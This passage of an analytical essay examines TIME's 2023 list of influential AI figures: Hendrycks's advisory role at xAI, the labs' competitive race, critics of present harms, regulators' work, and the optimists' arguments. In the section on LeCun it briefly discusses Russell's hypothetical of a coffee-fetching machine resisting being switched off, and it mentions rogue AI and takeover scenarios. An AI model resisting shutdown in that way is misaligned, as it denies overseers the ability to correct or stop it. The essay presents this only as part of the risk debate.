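Hendrycks was still almost certainly less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, though the figures don't show by how much. If he thought an arms race had more than a 5 per cent chance of happening, the formula puts his overall estimate below 99 per cent, even if he considered catastrophe certain without a race. He seems to have thought a race quite likely. Both numbers are also personal judgements about something that has never happened, so Yudkowsky's "99 per cent" is less precise than it sounds.

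### Warning about a race and joining it

Hendrycks's profile also describes how he became safety adviser to Musk's AI company, xAI. When reports appeared that Musk would found a new AI company, the newsletter Hendrycks edited warned that this would probably increase competition between developers and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company planned to approach safety. The conversation led to the adviser job, which Hendrycks took while continuing to run the Center for AI Safety.

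Hendrycks told TIME that the warning still stood and that competitive pressure was "the largest risk factor". When he raised the issue with Musk at their first meeting, Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race." Hendrycks hoped that governments or international institutions would deal with the problem. In the meantime, he expected xAI to become a leading company anyway because of Musk's resources, and he preferred to advise it on safety. He took a salary of $1 a year and held no shares, to avoid a conflict of interest. He also thought that companies were "potentially a bit of a distraction" from the more dangerous competition between countries.

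This is a reasonable answer if xAI would have grown just as fast without Hendrycks. One adviser probably made little difference to its growth, and he may have made the company's systems somewhat safer. But a safety adviser with his reputation could also have helped xAI recruit researchers and reassure regulators, which would have made it a stronger competitor. The $1 salary removes the financial conflict of interest, but he was still advising a company whose conduct his own organisation commented on. TIME also doesn't mention him having any power to stop xAI from training or releasing a model. Militaries would very likely be getting much of their AI from companies like xAI, so competition between countries is hard to separate from competition between companies.

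Musk's own position was more awkward. In March he signed a letter asking every lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and in July he launched xAI. Starting a company did not strictly contradict the letter, but it added a well-funded competitor to what the signatories had called an "out-of-control race". Altman, Hassabis and the Amodeis had similarly signed the Statement while running labs that were building ever more capable models. Their usual defence resembles Hendrycks's: someone will build the technology, so it had better be people who take the danger seriously. Even if they all believe this sincerely, their labs are still racing each other.

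Later events have somewhat weakened that defence. Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to shiny products. He stayed in the industry, joining Anthropic the same month. Sutskever also left OpenAI that May. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, one of the investors among TIME's 2023 Leaders, and announced that the company would build only a safe superintelligence. He was trying to escape commercial pressure, but his company added another competitor to the industry. Christiano moved into government in April 2024, when the US Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. His job there was to test advanced models rather than build them.

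The labs never held the joint six-month pause in training that the signatories of the 2023 letter had asked for, and no government imposed a moratorium.

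## How the list treated present harms, regulation and optimism

In its press release, TIME named nine scientists, researchers and activists, and said the group included people focused on "AI ethics, bias and safety". Tegmark, whose institute published the pause letter, comes first, followed by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In March, Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and a fourth researcher had complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's better proposals, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. TIME's grouping hid this dispute, one of the sharpest on the list, and a reader would probably have taken Tegmark and Bender for colleagues.

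### Critics of present harms

Ten people on the list stand out for their work on harms AI already causes, or on exaggerated claims about it: Gebru, Bender, Mitchell, Joy Buolamwini, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Abeba Birhane, Richard Mathenge, Kelly McKernan, Narayanan and Kapoor. None of them is among the 25 people on the list known to have signed the Statement on AI Risk.

At least four people on the whole list worked for organisations whose main purpose was to study or reduce present harms, or to represent the people who suffer them. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which, according to MIT Media Lab's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini named to TIME's Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023), deals with facial recognition in policing, education and health care. Mathenge organised the African Content Moderators Union, and Rumman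 Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems for bias and other flaws.

Leike counted among the six people with jobs in catastrophic risk because of his team, not his employer. Under that looser rule, Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at Hugging Face, would be the fifth person with a job in present harms, and Revanur could be the sixth for her youth campaign. TIME therefore listed about as many people with jobs in present harms as in catastrophic risk. The count excludes critics at universities, including Bender and the two Princeton researchers. Gizmodo remarked on the "multitude of common AI critics" on the list.

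TIME explained Bender's view with a thought experiment from a 2020 paper. An octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and listens to the islanders' messages until it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. It still doesn't understand the messages, so it can't help when an islander needs advice about a bear. Bender thinks language models are like the octopus, and that the danger lies in people believing the models understand. Her more practical complaints are that the models use a lot of energy, worsen bias, produce confident-sounding falsehoods and often work badly in languages other than English. The octopus argument is a weak reply to Hinton or Yudkowsky, though, because a system could be dangerous without understanding anything in Bender's sense.

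TIME called Bender a "crucial foil" to a "growing chorus of alarmists". That description of alarmists covers Hinton and Russell, whose warnings TIME had presented respectfully in their entries. The magazine seems to have written each profile in sympathy with its subject's views.

Mitchell was more worried about the people building AI than about the technology. She told TIME that an insular culture at AI companies excluded women and people of colour, and that the companies talked of aligning systems with human values while treating values in an "oversimplified mathematical way". This objection applies to much alignment research, since a system that reliably does what its makers want is only as good as their aims. She also doubted that freely available models did net harm, because anyone spreading malicious material still needs social media or another service to distribute it.

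Other critics had studied the harm AI causes or experienced it themselves. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru showed that commercial programs for guessing gender from a photograph were wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Raji worked with Buolamwini on a follow-up audit. Birhane found pornographic and racist material in a large public dataset of images. McKernan, an artist, was suing the companies behind the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney over their use of artists' work. In August 2024 a federal judge let the artists' main copyright claims go ahead.

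*Kenya's Richard Mathenge makes Time Magazine's list of 100 most influential people* (Musau, 2023) describes Mathenge as one of the Kenyan workers who helped train ChatGPT before its release. More than 150 people voted to form the moderators' union at a meeting in Nairobi in May 2023, and organisers put its membership at about 400 by October. *African content moderators push Big Tech on rights in union move* (BusinessLIVE, 2023) lists the moderators' grievances as poor pay, short contracts and a lack of mental health support, all of which can be assessed without a theory of future AI.

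Narayanan and Kapoor mostly checked other people's claims. Matsakis (2023) wrote in *The Princeton researchers calling out ‘AI snake oil’* that they stepped in as "the voices of reason" when a study that seemed to show ChatGPT getting "dumber" spread online in July 2023. They are sceptical of both boasts and warnings about AI, so they fit awkwardly among campaigners against bias.

### Officials and the rules they worked on

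The officials had very different amounts of power. Margrethe Vestager was promoting a binding law for the whole European Union, while Elham Tabassi had led work on voluntary guidance.

| Person | Main work on AI by September 2023 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Margrethe Vestager, European Commission | Presented the proposed EU AI Act in 2021 | Entered into force in August 2024; the Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models began in August 2026 |
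| Anna Eshoo, US Congress | Sponsored a bill to give researchers public computing power for AI | Did not pass before she retired in January 2025, though a pilot scheme opened in 2024 |
| Ted Lieu, US Congress | Proposed a national AI commission and a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons without human control | Neither bill passed in that Congress |
| Audrey Tang, Taiwan | Backed public assemblies on how AI should behave | Tang left the ministry in May 2024 |
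| Omar Al Olama, United Arab Emirates | Minister for AI since 2017, with a national strategy | The strategy runs to 2031 |
| Elham Tabassi, NIST | Led the AI Risk Management Framework | NIST added guidance on generative AI in July 2024; use remains voluntary |
| Alondra Nelson, formerly of the White House | Oversaw the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Never became law, and lapsed as policy under Trump in 2025 |

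Al Olama's government built AI as well as regulating it. *Bengio Too Is Anxious About AI* (2023), an issue of Andrew Ng's newsletter *The Batch*, reported that an institute in Abu Dhabi had produced the top open-source language model on Hugging Face's leaderboard.

TIME's interview *Elham Tabassi* gives the fullest account of how a rule came about. Tabassi said she had proposed moving NIST's work "from principles to practice". Congress then ordered the agency to write a voluntary framework, and her team consulted lawyers, psychologists and philosophers as well as engineers before publishing it in January 2023. The framework asks an organisation to identify a system's risks, rank them and decide how much risk to accept. Tabassi's example was facial recognition, which is far less risky for unlocking a phone than for police work, so one fixed rule would suit neither use.

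She didn't promise to eliminate risk, and she admitted it was very difficult to measure how people used a voluntary tool. Microsoft said it had aligned its practices with the framework, but a company's own statement is weak evidence that its behaviour changed. The method also suits present harms better than the risk of extinction. A bank can decide how many wrong loan decisions to tolerate, but an AI lab has no comparable right to decide how much extinction risk everyone else should bear.

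Nelson's Blueprint was even weaker, and TIME called it neither binding nor enforceable. TIME presented it as part of the White House's response to rapid changes in generative AI, but it came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Its principles, which include protection from discrimination by algorithms and the right to a human alternative, apply mainly to the kinds of automated decisions that had already caused problems for years.

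Lieu and Tang had signed the Statement on AI Risk, so not all the officials sided with the critics. The EU's legislators addressed both sides' concerns in the final AI Act, which bans some present uses, such as social scoring, and puts extra duties on makers of the most capable models.

### Three optimists with different arguments

Andreessen, LeCun and Ng all rejected the warnings of extinction, but only Andreessen made a general case against regulation. He set it out in June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an Andreessen Horowitz essay of nearly 7,000 words. He told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

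Andreessen (2023) argues that people own and control AI as they do any other technology, so it won't come to life and decide to kill them. He sees the fear as another of the moral panics that new inventions always set off. He also asks for a testable hypothesis, including what observation would prove the pessimists wrong and how anyone would know that danger was close. SiliconANGLE (2023) explains that he divides those raising the alarm into "Baptists", who believe in the cause, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it. The terms come from Prohibition, when both groups had reason to want alcohol banned.

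His best point is the demand for a test, because Yudkowsky, for instance, named no observation that could count against his figure of 99 per cent. His argument from past panics is weaker, because Hinton and Bengio helped to invent the modern AI they now fear, while few of the people who feared the elevator had invented it.

TIME gave readers little of this reasoning. Its profile quoted Andreessen's hope that AI could improve "everything we care about", then noted that his fund had backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. It also mentioned his earlier enthusiasm for cryptocurrency, which had turned out badly. His financial interest is a good reason to check his argument, but readers could not do that without seeing more of it.

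LeCun got a much better hearing. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, the interviewer asked why he was so sure that AI wouldn't threaten the world, and he answered with the history of jet aircraft. He said anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for an engine to explode, but engineers made jets safe over decades, and nobody would have put a thousand people on an untested one. He would give AI systems fixed objectives that prevent forbidden outputs, and he compared writing those objectives to writing laws.

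TIME's editors added that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. Their note points to the weakness in the comparison, which is that nobody could learn from an extinction the way engineers learn from a crash. LeCun could reply that small failures would come first, and that labs would fix them before building anything powerful enough to kill everyone. His underlying disagreement with Yudkowsky is about whether labs could foresee the later failures from the early ones.

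LeCun also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, citing orangutans, which are clever but aren't social and have no desire to rule anybody. This counters a crude version of the fear, but Russell's version doesn't depend on a desire to dominate. A machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

LeCun was more accommodating when he testified in the Senate twelve days after the list came out. He backed the White House's voluntary commitments and welcomed work on transparency requirements and safety testing (*Testimony of Yann LeCun*, 2023). He mainly asked that companies develop AI openly rather than leave it to "a handful of companies" working in private. This policy also suited the business of his employer, Meta, which gave away its models.

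Ng was the least certain of the three. In the opening letter of the June newsletter, he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, and that it had large benefits for health care, education and road safety. He accepted that bias, lost jobs and concentrated power were real risks. Because he respected Hinton and Bengio, he promised to keep an open mind and talk to people who might explain the danger. After TIME listed him, he told Clara Shih, another of its Leaders, in Salesforce's *The Next Big Questions in AI Research with Andrew Ng* that the risk was "really overblown".

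### Whether talk of extinction distracts

Bender called talk of AI doom a huge distraction from the technology's real harms, which Ng summarized as "discrimination, surveillance, pollution of the information ecosystem, data theft, labor exploitation". Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, dismissed the Statement as "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Their case depends on at least three claims: that focusing on extinction takes attention away from people already harmed, that it helps large companies, and that present harms deserve priority.

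The claim about attention seems more plausible for legislators than for the public, because legislators have limited time. Ng complained that regulators were spending time on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons when they could be passing rules on privacy or competition, and Lieu had sponsored a bill to prevent such launches. People's concern isn't limited in the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about current harms.

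Policy and public debate don't show much displacement either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument "largely unsupported", because attention to immediate problems held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. That attention might still have grown faster otherwise, and funding and expertise could shift without any change in public opinion. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. In the United States, by contrast, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from Tabassi's framework, for political reasons that had little to do with fear of extinction.

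Critics give two reasons for thinking the warnings help companies. Mitchell says in TIME's *Margaret Mitchell* that talk of AI ending the world makes products look more powerful than they are. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that industry leaders were proposing rules that would "further cement their power". Andreessen's complaint about Bootleggers is similar, but he concluded that governments should leave AI companies alone, whereas Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wanted institutions that would restrain them.

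Not every executive found the warnings useful. Grunewald's *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* quotes Gomez of Cohere calling debates about a superintelligent takeover "an absurd use of our time". A warning can also be both profitable and true. The benefit to Altman is a reason to distrust his proposals for regulation, but it has no bearing on whether Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely, is right.

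Lazar and his co-authors accepted that recent progress had perhaps made an AI system more likely to go rogue. They argued that other risks were just as important and much more urgent, and that governments could act on them now without waiting for an unpredictable scientific advance. They also doubted that a society unwilling to deal with present harms would manage future ones. Mitchell made the moral argument in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

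The philosopher Huw Price replied to this kind of argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), after an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He asked why anyone should have to choose between short-term and long-term risks, and appealed to the risk-management principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before one can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. So Andreessen's demand for a test can't settle the matter, because waiting for proof could itself be fatal. But anyone can invent a terrible scenario and give it a small probability, and Price's principle doesn't provide the evidence needed to distinguish AI from such inventions.

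Officials can pay moderators properly and test powerful models in the same year, and some measures, such as outside audits, serve both purposes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and rejects any sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks, which is a reasonable defence of TIME's grouping. But officials still have to choose how to use limited money and legislative time, and TIME's readers needed to know that Tegmark and Gebru would choose differently.

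### What they have said since

Few of these people appear to have changed their minds. In January 2026 Andreessen's firm re-released a talk he gave about his essay, with a note calling fears of existential catastrophe "misplaced", according to a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). Gebru was still working on racism and bias in algorithms, according to RWJF's *How a Black Woman is Making AI a Force for Equity* (2025), which describes the foundation's support for DAIR. Bender has co-written the book *The AI Con*, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

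LeCun left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which had raised $1.03 billion by March 2026. According to TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2026), he still thinks that making language models ever larger won't lead to human-level intelligence. Such models have, however, become far better at reasoning since he told the Senate that their abilities were limited. Much of TIME's 2023 interview with him was about human extinction, but its 2026 profile doesn't mention the subject.

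Narayanan may have moved a little further from the warnings. In 2025 he and Kapoor described AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, and criticised both utopians and pessimists for treating it as something like a separate species (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). That view leaves less room for a rogue system than the 2023 essay did. However, he wrote that essay with two other people, and its concession on this point may have been theirs.
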